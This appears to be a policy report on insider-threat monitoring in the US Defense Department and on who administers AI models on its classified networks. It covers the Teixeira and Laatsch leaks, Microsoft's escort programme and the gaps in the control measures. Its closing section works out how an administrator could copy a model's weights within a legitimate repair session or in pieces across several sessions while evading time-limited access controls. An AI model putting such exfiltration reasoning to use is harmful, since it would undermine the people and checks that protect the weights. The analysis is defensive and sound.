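| Keystroke monitoring | The keys a person presses | The command that adds a name to the permission list |
| Full application content | E-mail, chat, and data coming in or going out | A backup exported to another machine |
| Screen capture | Images of the display | An intelligence report open in a browser |
| File shadowing | A document's movements, even under a new name | A report copied to a different folder |
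| Attribution | The specific person behind each action | Which of three technicians used a shared administrator password |

The phrase "at any time" describes what an agency must be able to do, and may not mean that it records every keystroke of every user. According to *Spy-catcher saw “stupid” tech errors others made* (Anderson, 2025), Laatsch's job included "enabling user monitoring" on people with access to DIA systems, some of whom were under secret internal investigation. DIA may therefore keep a basic record on everyone and turn on closer monitoring for some.

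UAM collects its data on the user's device. Servers and applications also keep audit logs, and a separate directive, CNSSD 1015, covers how agencies gather and analyse them, according to NITTF's list of technical bulletins. Investigating an administrator may require both the workstation's record of the command typed and the server's log of what changed.

The task force also wants agencies to feed the data into a system that can pick out unusual behaviour. This is difficult with administrators, whose normal work looks unusual. They log in at night, open other people's folders and move a great deal of data during a backup. Software that compares them with analysts will raise constant false alarms, but excluding them will leave real misuse undetected. Comparing administrators with others in the same job, and checking their activity against repair tickets or the requests they made through a PAM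 tool, would probably work better.

### From a workstation to the analysis centre

Each Defense Department component must have an insider-threat hub, a staff unit that combines monitoring data with other information about a person. *The DOD Insider Threat Program* (2024), an instruction usually called DoDI 5205.16, sets out the hubs' duties.

Suppose the monitoring software at an air base records a maintenance technician opening 40 intelligence reports in one night. The analysis system flags this as unusual and alerts the Air Force's hub. An analyst there might first look for an innocent explanation, such as a repair ticket for the site that holds the reports. If there is none, the analyst can check other records, including security incident reports and disciplinary files.

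The instruction also requires components to have procedures for commanders and security managers to report worrying behaviour to the hub. At Otis, a hub could have compared the three memoranda about Teixeira with a record of his searches, but only if someone had sent it the memoranda and the unit had been able to monitor what he viewed.

If the technician belongs to a different component, the hub that noticed the behaviour must promptly tell the technician's own hub. The chief of the National Guard Bureau has to write procedures for applying these rules to Guard personnel, whose status can change between state and federal service.

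If the behaviour meets a reporting threshold, the hub enters the case in a department-wide case management system. The case then goes to DITMAC, an analysis centre at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which the agency describes in *DOD Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center (DITMAC)*. DITMAC analyses the case and recommends how to reduce the risk. The hub carries out the recommendations, which for a technician might include an interview or the suspension of an account, and DITMAC follows the case until it is resolved.

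Defense Department components must refer suspected crimes to criminal investigators as soon as possible, and must send military counterintelligence any signs of a link to a foreign government.

DITMAC depends on the hubs to recognise and report cases. The instruction refers to reporting thresholds and timelines but doesn't list them, so it is unclear whether a technician's reading of material not needed for work would qualify without some sign of a leak. The hubs also deal with violence and self-harm, which the official definition of an insider threat includes. The department created DITMAC itself in 2014 after a shooting at the Washington Navy Yard, according to ClearanceJobs. An analyst assessing a threat of violence will reasonably leave a technician's browsing until later.

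### The December 2024 instruction

DoDI 5205.16 took effect on 20 December 2024, 20 months after Teixeira's arrest. It replaced a directive from 2014 and absorbed ten memoranda and the separate instruction on DITMAC. Much of it gathers existing rules into one document. The leak may have influenced the drafting, but the references do not include Austin's 2023 memos on classified information, so it is hard to attribute any particular requirement to the leak.

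The instruction requires components to monitor classified systems, including those contractors run for the department, in accordance with CNSSD 504. DCSA assesses each component's programme, in addition to the yearly self-assessments that date from President Obama's 2011 order. DCSA's assessments offer some protection against the kind of overconfidence that inspectors found at Otis. Analysts in the hubs must earn two professional certificates within two years of starting.

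The clearest change concerns unclassified networks. According to a 2015 assessment by DoD OIG, the 2014 directive had extended the national minimum standards, written for classified networks, to the department's information networks more generally. Under the new instruction, components monitor unclassified systems based on their own priorities and risk assessments.

The department had already begun to reduce monitoring there. One of the memoranda that the instruction absorbed, dated 29 August 2023, was titled a "stand-down" of user activity monitoring on NIPRNet. Two months earlier, Austin had called for better threat monitoring across all the department's networks. The instruction does not explain the stand-down. The change would not have affected the monitoring of someone like Teixeira, who read intelligence on JWICS, but administrators of NIPRNet systems may now be watched less closely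 than those on classified networks.

The U.S. Department of Defense instruction does not mention privileged users or privileged accounts. An administrator is subject to the same requirements as any other insider, a term that covers everyone who has or once had authorised access.

Stricter rules may exist outside the public text. NITTF lists a September 2016 version of CNSSD 504 with an added annex on "Privileged User and Privileged Access Controls", which the task force has not released. The date suggests that the government drew up special controls for administrators after Snowden's disclosures and well before Teixeira's. The 2024 instruction cites a September 2021 version of CNSSD 504, and whether that version keeps the annex is unclear. If it does, components have to apply the annex on classified systems, even though the 2024 instruction never refers to administrators.

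JWICS complicates monitoring further because the instruction leaves the Director of National Intelligence's authority over SCI in place. The instruction requires the department's chief information officer to ensure consistent monitoring across the director's systems and the department's own. Otherwise, a Guard technician could work in a room where DIA monitored one machine and the Air Force monitored another under different rules.

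### The joint office and the overdue policy

The joint office in Austin's June 2023 memo was the Joint Management Office for Insider Threat and Cyber Capabilities. It was to oversee user activity monitoring (UAM) and to improve threat monitoring across the department's networks. The 90-day deadline covered only a plan, so officials could have met it without opening an office.

The department had tried to centralise this work before. During the 2015 assessment, an official in the intelligence under secretary's office told the auditors that the lack of a single insider-threat office was a problem. The official had received no feedback from the military services since the 2014 directive, and asked the auditors how the services' programmes were doing. DoD OIG recommended an office with primary responsibility and a plan to fund the programme fully. A March 2017 memorandum established an "Insider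 Threat Enterprise Program Management Office", and the 2024 instruction cancelled that memorandum along with the others.

The 2024 instruction does not mention Austin's joint office either. It makes the under secretary for intelligence and security and the chief information officer jointly responsible for overseeing UAM and improving threat monitoring across all networks, which are almost exactly the joint office's intended duties. Perhaps the two officials absorbed its work, or perhaps the office exists under a separate order. The instruction does not show whether anyone staffed or funded it.

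President Obama's 2011 order came with no dedicated funds for insider-threat programmes, so the services paid for them out of existing budgets and moved slowly. In 2015 the auditors found that none of the services fully met the minimum standards for monitoring. DISA supplied some network monitoring tools, but they did not meet the requirements for user activity monitoring (UAM). The Marine Corps had a programme ready in September 2014 but was still waiting six months later for approval to run it on its part of JWICS. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had offered some help with the cost of monitoring JWICS, and the services' intelligence organisations were eligible for it.

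A new office would not necessarily improve the monitoring itself. Rajan Koo of DTEX Systems, which sells monitoring software, told ClearanceJobs that the UAM requirements were more than a decade old and produced data that was useful only after a leak. He wanted more emphasis on early warning signs. DTEX has a commercial interest in that argument, but the argument applies fairly well to administrators. A warning that a technician's reading has changed could help a supervisor sooner than a screenshot of an open report, which helps a prosecutor after a leak.

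The department was also slow to write a policy on monitoring. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of Combatant Commands' Insider Threat Programs* (2019), most of which is classified, recommended that the chief information officer issue a UAM policy and strategy. The 2014 directive already required one. The recommendation was still open in April 2024, almost five years later. So when Sherman ordered components in April 2023 to put monitoring tools on classified computers, the auditors still counted his office's policy on those tools as unfinished.

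The 2024 instruction again makes the chief information officer responsible for policies and strategies that include user activity monitoring (UAM) standards, but it does not itself provide them. The officer may have issued the policy since then, in which case the auditors could have closed the recommendation.

### Who can read or change the records?

Each component's insider-threat programme has "operational control" over the monitoring tools, including their configuration and use, and must consult the component's chief information officer. This is sensible because it keeps the technicians who run a network from deciding how closely to monitor themselves. But the instruction does not specify who maintains the servers that hold the records, or require a second person to approve changes to them.

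A person with a privileged account on a server that stores audit records might be able to delete or edit them, just as a storage technician can bypass a document portal. The usual protection is to immediately send a copy of each record to a system that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. If a different organisation runs that system, someone can compare the two copies and find any changes an administrator made to the original.

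Some monitoring products also record what their own operators do. Everfox's *EverShield User Activity Monitoring (UAM)* (2025), a sales datasheet, advertises unalterable logs of operators' activity under the name "watch the watcher". Such a log would reveal an operator who looked up a colleague without a reason, if someone outside the team read it. The datasheet is not evidence that the department uses the technology.

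CNSSD 504 also requires safeguards for the data, a chain of custody (a record of everyone who has handled the evidence) and at least five years' storage, according to DTEX's *CNSSD 504 Requirements Mapping*. DTEX's software collects about five megabytes per user per day. For a million JWICS users, that would be roughly nine petabytes over five years, excluding screenshots, and a store of that size needs several administrators.

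Access to monitoring records is itself a form of privileged access. A screenshot of a top-secret report is another copy of the report, and a keystroke record may include passwords. Monitoring therefore exposes a new collection of sensitive material to the hub's analysts and technical staff, who need clearances at least as high as those of the people they monitor. Components could limit this exposure by showing analysts a summary of an alert first and requiring approval before anyone opens the captured content.

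Case files need similar protection from the hub's own staff. According to the court record quoted by ClearanceJobs, Laatsch told an undercover agent that his colleagues could not easily open a case on him without his knowledge, because they would have to change his permissions and he would notice. An investigation of someone in the hub should probably begin outside it, with records the hub's staff cannot see. The referral routes to criminal investigators and military counterintelligence make that possible.

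### The prosecution of Nathan Laatsch

Laatsch joined DIA as a civilian in 2019. An FBI affidavit quoted in Law&Crime's *Intelligence worker unhappy with Trump admin tried to share classified info* described him as a data scientist and information security specialist who worked on insider-threat tools and had access to highly restricted programmes. He probably had a privileged account on the monitoring system, since he could turn on monitoring of other people, but reports on the court papers do not list his system privileges.

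In March 2025 he e-mailed a friendly foreign government, offering it finished intelligence reports and some unprocessed intelligence, and wrote that he did not share the Trump administration's values. The FBI opened its operation after a tip about the offer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information*. He had attached pictures of two government identity cards with his name and photograph blacked out, but investigators identified him from other details on one of them, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. An FBI agent then wrote to him, posing as an official of that government.

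The Justice Department thanked DIA for its cooperation but attributed the start of the case to the tip, not to DIA's monitoring. This does not show that the monitoring failed. By the department's account, Laatsch began copying documents only after exchanging messages with the agent, so the software may have had little to detect before the tip. When he did start copying, the FBI was already investigating him and had reasons to let him continue.

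He avoided making electronic copies at work by writing the material out by hand. Cameras inside DIA recorded him taking notes at his desk, although it is unclear whether they were already there or investigators installed them for the case. On 1 May he left a drive with nine documents in a park. On 29 May he handed over more than 20 others, and agents arrested him. The FBI controlled both exchanges and no foreign government received the documents, according to *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case* (Belmore, 2026).

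The 2023 reforms are better judged by what Laatsch could read than by how the FBI caught him. JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty* reports that eight of the nine documents on the drive contained top-secret SCI. Two years after Austin and Sherman ordered tighter access to classified data, Laatsch, a technical specialist in an insider-threat office, still had access to finished intelligence.

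Laatsch may have had a legitimate reason for some of that access. Someone who investigates leaks may need to see what a suspect read, and the court papers refer to repositories that Laatsch could reach "by virtue of his position". The public accounts do not show whether his work required those repositories, or whether any JWICS user could have opened the same reports. Austin's review of SCI approvals would not have affected him, because it applied to components outside the intelligence community and DIA is part of that community.

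A single prosecution also can't show how often monitoring works. If a hub's alert leads to a quiet reprimand or a closed account, the public may never hear of it. Nobody can count the people who decided against leaking because they expected someone to notice. In another case, Abraham Lemma, a former IT contractor at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, and at two other departments, admitted in November 2026 to conspiring to commit espionage for Ethiopia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026). Two cases are too few to show whether betrayals by technical workers have become more or less common since 2023.

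Federal prosecutors charged Laatsch with attempting to transmit national defence information to a foreign government (*United States v. Vilas Laatsch*, 2025). He first pleaded not guilty, then pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026. The maximum sentence is life in prison. JNS reported that under the plea agreement he will recommend at least 11 years and prosecutors will recommend no more than 18. A judge will decide the sentence on 27 January 2027.

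## Who would administer an AI model on a Defense Department network?

Technology companies' employees would do much of the work of administering the models. The department buys its main AI models as commercial services, so a cloud provider's staff probably run the machines, while the department's own staff and other contractors manage the applications that users see. Officials and companies have disclosed many of the models in use, but they have seldom disclosed who hosts them.

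An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists largely of its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere with suitable hardware. On a classified network, the prompts users send and the outputs they receive may also contain secrets. An administrator may have access to the weights, to the prompts and outputs, to both, or to neither.

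### The models in use

The department grades cloud services by "impact level", or IL. IL5 is the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified information, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). IL6 covers secret data, and IL7 is a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The three levels roughly match NIPRNet, SIPRNet and top-secret networks such as JWICS, respectively.

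GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. On 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government (Vincent 2026: *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). All three run at IL5. The platform had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley 2026: *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). An administrator who could read its stored conversations might therefore see work from across the department.

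Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, was the first frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models) on the department's classified systems. It arrived through partnerships with other contractors that began in 2024, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The company wrote in March 2026 that Claude was reportedly still the only frontier model on those systems. Microsoft had announced in April 2025 that its service offering OpenAI's models was authorised at every classification level, but authorisation does not show that anyone in the department was using it.

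By then the department was trying to remove Claude. Anthropic had refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and the department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026. The department's 1 May announcement, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, lists agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the developer of Grok), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle. All eight are to provide resources for IL6 and IL7.

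That announcement is weak evidence of what was running. Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies were still settling their contracts, and the department gave no dates for putting their models on the networks. Firmer evidence came in September, when Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Claude and the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that users of Maven, an intelligence and targeting system from the software company Palantir, already had newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

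| Deployment | Grade | Publicly known host |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government on GenAI.mil | IL5 | Google Cloud supplies the product; exact site not public |
| ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil | IL5 | An isolated system in a government environment; provider not named |
| Grok for Government on GenAI.mil | IL5 | Not public |
| Claude, which the department was removing in September 2026 | Classified | AWS |
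| ChatGPT on Maven | Classified | A cloud service; provider not named |
| Grok on Maven | Classified | Not public |
| Other models under the May 2026 agreements | IL6 and IL7 | Not public |

The top-secret entries are the least certain. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its account of the February deal, OpenAI wrote that defence intelligence agencies "like the NSA" would not use its services without a new agreement. DIA, which provides JWICS, is also a defence intelligence agency. But the May announcement included OpenAI at IL7. The company may have made a further agreement, or its IL7 customers may be military commands rather than intelligence agencies.

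### Where the weights sit

A component could rent a model in a commercial provider's government cloud, install it in a government data centre, or put it on an isolated site with no internet connection. The choice affects who employs the administrators. In a provider's cloud they are mostly the provider's staff, while in a government data centre they may be civil servants, military technicians or contractors.

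These arrangements can overlap. Cloud companies run separate, disconnected regions for secret and top-secret customers, and Google also sells a version of its cloud that customers can install on their own premises and run without any link to Google. OpenAI says its classified service is "cloud-only", which rules out small devices in the field, but the machines could still be in a cloud company's building or the department's own. Since 2022 the department has had a joint contract with AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for unclassified, secret and top-secret cloud services, so those four are the most likely hosts.

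Defense contractors may also host models. Konkel (2026) reported in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* that AWS launched a secret-level cloud in June 2026 for companies' own classified work. A contractor that ran a model there for a military project would have its own administrators in addition to AWS's.

Developers have been guarded about their models' weights. An Anthropic official said in August 2025, "we do not share our model weights", according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI office, wanted to know whether any of the department's suppliers had handed over their weights. He thought that would be "a big deal", because the government could do much more with the weights than with access to a model. The department gave no details.

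Anthropic's statement seems hard to reconcile with Claude's presence on classified networks. A disconnected network cannot send prompts to Anthropic's commercial servers, so it must contain a copy of the weights. The likely explanation is that AWS stored the copy and the department received only the right to use the model. If so, AWS administrators may have had more direct access to the weights than any government employee.

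Keeping the weights secret matters less for some of the newer models. Michael told CNBC in May that the agreements covered both open-source and proprietary models. NVIDIA, for example, publishes the weights of some of its models. An administrator who copied an unmodified version would get nothing the public can't already download, though the prompts would still need protection.

That changes if engineers train a model further on classified documents. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned in the same DefenseScoop article that outsiders might extract such material from a model's answers. The weights would then need the same protection as a classified document. Anthropic has built a custom version of Claude for classified networks. OpenAI's contract has a heading for the "refinement" of "mission models", but the department blacked out the text beneath it, according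 to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Neither fact shows that anyone used classified documents in training.

### The staff, layer by layer

Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise a secret report. The application checks the analyst's account, attaches the report to the prompt and sends both to the model service. The service passes them to a server that already has the model's weights loaded in its AI chips' memory. The server computes a summary, and the application displays it and usually saves the conversation.

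Several groups of administrators keep an AI model working on a Defense Department network. No deployment's staffing list is public, so the table below is an inference from how such services normally operate.

| Staff | Likely employer | Access to weights | Access to prompts and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre technicians | Cloud provider or its subcontractor; DISA, DIA or a contractor at a government site | Not from encrypted disks | Not from encrypted disks |
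| Cloud and storage administrators | Cloud provider | Yes, if they can also use the keys | Saved copies, if they can also use the keys |
| Administrators of the machines that run the model | Cloud provider, or a component's staff or contractor if it runs its own copy | Yes | Yes |
| Operators of the model service | Cloud provider or developer | Usually no need to open the files | Probably, when they investigate faults |
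| Application administrators | The component, or a contractor such as Palantir | No | Yes |
| The developer's cleared engineers | The developer | Depends on the deployment | Depends on the deployment |

A data-centre technician replaces failed disks and chips. The job requires physical access to the equipment but no ability to log in.

Cloud and storage administrators manage the service that holds the files. They can move, copy or restore the weights without running the model.

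The administrators of the machines that run the model have the broadest access. The server has to decrypt the weights to use them, and it ordinarily handles prompts in readable form too. Some newer chips can encrypt data in memory so that even the machine's administrator can't read it, but the department has not announced whether it uses this feature for its AI models. Without it, one privileged account could expose both the developer's weights and any secret report an analyst includes in a prompt.

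Operators of the model service install new versions, add capacity and adjust filters. They may also control the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. In July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts. Khlaaf attributed the posts to a change that staff at Grok's developer had made to the system prompt. An operator who controls the system prompt can therefore alter what every user reads without copying a file or opening a user's prompt.

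Application administrators are closest to the users' work, because the application has to store the chats, files, projects and custom assistants that the Department of War says ChatGPT Mil is built around. The department runs its AI expansion through its Chief Digital and AI Office and Michael's office, so their staff or contractors probably administer GenAI.mil. An official told Vincent in September that the platform had no API, which would let other software send prompts to a model. Without one, components can't easily build their own applications on the platform, so most of the administration stays centralised.

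Palantir's engineers presumably do much of this work on Maven. An application that searches documents for its users may read a shared folder through an account that can open everything. An administrator who can use that account, or change how the application checks users' permissions, has much the same power as the storage technician in the earlier example.

### Two kinds of developer access

OpenAI and Anthropic have described very different roles for their own engineers. OpenAI runs what it calls a safety stack, which includes programs called classifiers that look for prohibited uses. The company said it can update the classifiers and use them to verify for itself that the department keeps to the agreed limits. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the department, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

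A classifier can inspect prompts automatically, but if it flags one about a military operation, someone may have to read that prompt to decide whether the flag was right. An OpenAI employee who did so would have to hold a clearance and have a need to know about the operation. OpenAI has not explained who reviews flagged prompts or whether those prompts leave the classified network.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told a court that the company's staff could not log in to a department system to change or disable Claude, and could not see what military users typed. Updates needed approval from the government and the cloud provider, which WIRED identified as AWS in *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). A month later, Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no visibility into Claude and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed it, according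 to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic had a strong motive to play down its control, since the government claimed the company could sabotage military operations. The department wrote that it was working with cloud providers to make sure Anthropic's leaders could not change Claude on their own. Both accounts make the cloud provider the gatekeeper, so the dispute is better evidence of the importance of AWS's administrators than of Anthropic's.

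OpenAI's arrangement gives someone outside the military a chance to notice misuse, but it adds another company's staff to those who may see classified prompts. Anthropic's arrangement kept that group smaller but left the developer relying on its contract terms. Other developers' arrangements are less clear. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that all four AI contracts the department signed in July 2025, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, provide for a two-way exchange of information. Much of the paperwork is redacted, and it does not show whose engineers hold privileged accounts.

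### Rules for contractors and cloud staff

A military commander cannot discipline an AWS or OpenAI engineer the way the Air Force disciplined Teixeira's supervisors, so the Defense Department has to rely on contracts, security requirements and its power to withdraw a clearance.

The Defense Department's standard contract clause for cloud services requires the provider to meet DISA's cloud security requirements and report cyber incidents. The provider must keep government data in the United States or its territories unless the department agrees otherwise, and may not look at or use that data except as the contract allows. If one of the provider's administrators browsed an analyst's prompts out of curiosity, the provider would be in breach of the contract.

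The clause protects a developer's weights less clearly. It defines government data as material the government creates or obtains in the course of official business. Prompts and outputs easily fit that definition, but weights that a company owns and makes available to the department may not. Their protection probably depends more on the developer's private agreement with the cloud provider.

DISA sets stricter personnel requirements for more sensitive data. At IL4 and IL5, people who handle the data must be American citizens, nationals or permanent residents and pass background checks. At IL6, the provider's staff with access must be citizens with at least a secret clearance. Administrators of a top-secret system need a top-secret clearance, and also SCI approval if the system holds SCI.

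Companies doing classified work must also follow the rules of the National Industrial Security Program, which governs contractors. A company needs a facility clearance, and officials examine its ownership for foreign influence as part of that process. It must have an insider-threat programme and confirm each employee's need to know. Ordinarily, only U.S. citizens can receive a personal clearance, although a non-citizen with rare skills may get limited access in exceptional cases.

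A dispute between the Defense Department and an AI company does not automatically end the security clearances of the company's employees. Anthropic told a court in March 2026 that its staff still held theirs, days after the department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The clearances alone did not let those employees log in to the systems running Claude.

A separate 2023 manual, DoD Manual 8140.03, sets qualifications for cyber work. It assigns people to roles such as system administrator and specifies the training, education or certificates each role requires. It covers soldiers, civil servants and contractors, and contractors are supposed to arrive already qualified. The manual suits an engineer working inside a component. It probably has less influence on staff who maintain a commercial cloud for many customers, because their employer decides how to divide and assign the work.

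None of these rules was written mainly for model weights. A certificate in system administration shows that someone can run a server safely, but it may not cover the software that runs a large AI model. The Zero Trust requirements for temporary administrator rights apply here too, but a component can enforce them directly only on accounts it controls.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

A company can meet a citizenship rule while leaving the skilled work to people the rule excludes. In July 2025, Renee Dudley reported in ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the department's cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances supervised the engineers.

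Microsoft's foreign engineers worked on the government systems through escorts and did not log in themselves. When something needed repair, an engineer in China took the job and met an escort by video call. The engineer sent the commands, and the escort entered them into the federal cloud. DISA said the foreign experts had no direct, hands-on access and only advised authorised administrators.

That description was accurate about who typed the commands, but many escorts could not judge what the commands did. Some were former military personnel with little programming experience, and one job advertisement offered pay starting at $18 an hour. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious," one escort told ProPublica, "but we really can't tell." A former Microsoft engineer gave the example of a script whose name suggested that it fixed servers, and said the escort would not know if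 it did something harmful instead.

The systems involved, at IL4 and IL5, held unclassified information, some of which directly supported military operations. They did not hold the secret or top-secret material on SIPRNet and JWICS. Microsoft said that it followed government requirements, trained its escorts and had an internal process for reviewing requests. The case is evidence of a weakness, but ProPublica did not report that any engineer had used it to plant malicious code or steal data.

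Officials seem to have known little about the arrangement. John Sherman, who as chief information officer had ordered components to remove unneeded privileged accounts in 2023, told ProPublica, "I probably should have known about this." ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department in early 2025. The plan mentioned escorted access but not foreign engineers, in China or elsewhere, so an official who read it could have approved the escorts without knowing that the engineers were foreign.

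### How the department and Congress responded

Senator Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth two days after the report, asking which contractors used Chinese personnel. The next day Microsoft announced that engineers in China would no longer support the department's cloud systems, and Hegseth ordered a two-week review.

In late August, Hegseth said the department had ended the arrangement and sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern. He demanded an outside audit of the programme, including the code the Chinese engineers had submitted, and ordered a separate investigation by the department's own experts. No findings from either are publicly known.

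The department then tightened its cloud requirements. It barred vendors from using personnel in China and other adversary countries, ProPublica reported in September. Escorts of other foreign workers now need technical knowledge of the work they supervise, and vendors have to keep detailed logs of it. Congress also banned direct and indirect access to the department's cloud systems by people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, in the annual defence act that President Trump signed in December 2025. The ban on indirect access covers the way Microsoft's engineers had worked, with someone else entering their commands.

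The ban addresses a real danger, since Chinese law can compel people in China to help the state's intelligence services. However, it does little about the gap in skill between an administrator and a supervisor. An escort who can't understand an engineer's script can't tell whether it is harmful, even if the engineer is American. Snowden, Teixeira and Laatsch were all Americans with clearances.

The rule that escorts must have technical knowledge addresses the problem more directly, but it is expensive. Someone able to check an expert's commands as they arrive could often do the repair alone, and companies use escorts partly because such people are scarce. For planned work, a reviewer can read a script beforehand and try it on a test system. That is harder during a failure, when the escort is under pressure to enter whatever the engineer recommends. The NSA's two-person rule for administrators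 has the same weakness if one of the two only watches.

GenAI.mil runs at IL5, one of the levels at which Microsoft used escorts. No public evidence shows that escorts have worked on it, and it opened months after Microsoft withdrew its engineers in China. But the department may well depend on a developer's engineers when a model behaves oddly, because few of its administrators will know the model as well as they do. If an engineer recommends a new filter setting, a competent supervisor can at least read the setting and ask what it does.

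A new version of the model is harder to check. The update is a file of billions of numbers, and even an expert can't tell from reading them how the model's behaviour has changed. A supervisor can compare checksums to confirm that the file is the one the developer approved, which would expose a substitution by the engineer who delivers it. To learn whether the approved version is sound, the department has to test it before deployment. Anthropic told the appeals court that the department was able to do this with Claude.

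## Would the reforms stop an administrator from copying a model?

The reforms alone would probably not stop an administrator from copying a model. The 2023 orders dealt mostly with documents and the people who read them, and the Zero Trust programme's rules for administrators deal mostly with who holds privileged rights and for how long. Several of these measures would make a thief easier to identify afterwards. But some administrators have to move the file containing an AI model's weights as part of their job, and none of the six measures compared below limits how much data they can copy while doing so.

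### Six measures and six groups of staff

The table assumes that a cloud company hosts an ordinary commercial model on a top-secret network and that a military component runs the application its analysts use. "Yes" means that the measure's own terms cover the person's work with the model. "Host's choice" means that the measure covers the person only if whoever runs the system decides it should.

| Staff | Need-to-know validation | Top Secret Control Officers | Website entitlement checks | PAM | Just-in-time access | UAM |
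|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre technicians | Yes, for any classified text they might see | Host's choice; an officer could register the disks they remove | No; they work on equipment, not web pages | No; the job needs no log-in | No; they have no administrator rights to limit | No; removing a disk involves no monitored computer |
| Cloud and storage administrators | Yes, for stored prompts | Host's choice; backup disks only | No; storage tools bypass the page | Host's choice; the provider issues their accounts | Host's choice, for the same reason | Yes; the system is classified |
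| Administrators of the machines that run the model | Yes, for prompts in memory | No; the register does not count files | No; they work beneath the application | Host's choice, unless a component runs the machines | Host's choice, with the same exception | Yes; the system is classified |
| Operators of the model service | Yes, for prompts they open to investigate faults | No; they handle no disks | No; they use a management console | Host's choice; the provider or developer issues their accounts | Host's choice, for the same reason | Yes; the system is classified |
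| Application administrators | Yes, for saved chats | No; saved chats are files | Host's choice; they may also run the check | Yes; the component issues their accounts | Yes, where the application supports it | Yes; the system is classified |
| The developer's cleared engineers | Yes, for prompts they review | Host's choice; drives that carry updates | Host's choice; only if they use the analysts' page | Host's choice, unless a component issues the account | Host's choice, with the same exception | Yes, when they log in |

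Every "yes" for need-to-know validation is about classified text. A storage administrator can copy the model's weights without reading any intelligence, so a validator may have nothing to refuse.

PAM and just-in-time access are most certain to cover application administrators, who normally have no access to the model's weights. Most people with that access work for the cloud provider, so the department would have to ask for these controls in a contract.

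Of the reforms, activity monitoring has the widest reach. The December 2024 instruction on insider threats covers classified systems that contractors run, and the Defense Department defines an insider threat to include the loss of "government or company information". An insider-threat hub could therefore investigate the theft of a developer's model weights even if they were unclassified. The instruction also assigns DCSA to assess cleared contractors' insider-threat programmes and makes an under secretary responsible for contract clauses that set uniform requirements.

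### Thirteen minutes to copy a terabyte

A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary inside a data centre, can move that file in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. If each parameter takes two bytes, the transfer lasts about 27 minutes.

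Suppose one of the servers running the model fails. An administrator requests two hours of administrator rights through the PAM tool to set up a replacement, which involves installing software, loading the weights and testing the result. The request is genuine, and a supervisor approves it after checking the repair ticket.

The connection could carry nine terabytes in two hours, enough for the copy the new server needs and eight more. Limiting it to less than about 1.1 gigabits per second would prevent even one copy in that time, but the administrator could not then finish the repair. Shortening the session would not solve the problem either, because any session long enough to load the weights onto a new server is also long enough to load them somewhere else.

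The administrator also doesn't have to finish copying within the session. They could copy a tenth of the file during each of ten repairs, or set up a program that starts copying at midnight. Withdrawing their log-in does not necessarily stop a program that is already running.

Time limits remain useful against a hacker who has stolen a log-in, but they do less against the administrator. The Department of Defense intends its least-privilege activity to let users reach only what they are authorised to reach "over a specific timeframe". An administrator with a fast connection would need very few hours of authorised access to copy a model.

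Monitoring software on the administrator's workstation might capture the command that starts the copy. But if the file moves directly between servers, only server and network logs would show how much data moved. An analyst who opens the alert the next morning can't prevent the copy. On an isolated network, though, the thief still has to get the file out of the building, and a quick alert might give guards time to find the drive that holds it.

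### Limits on volume, destination and decryption

A control on volume counts the data leaving the servers that hold the model. Under a limit of 10 megabits per second, copying the full weights would take more than nine days, and under a limit of one megabit per second it would take about three months. Analysts would hardly notice either limit, because a model's answers are small. A 500-word summary is about 3,000 bytes, so the 10-megabit limit allows some 400 summaries a second.

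The limit on transfer speed has to apply at the network boundary, since the servers inside need to load the weights quickly. Whoever administers the boundary equipment can raise the limit, so that job should belong to someone without rights over the model's servers. A thief could also copy the model over nine days without exceeding the limit, so somebody should monitor the total amount transferred as well as the speed.

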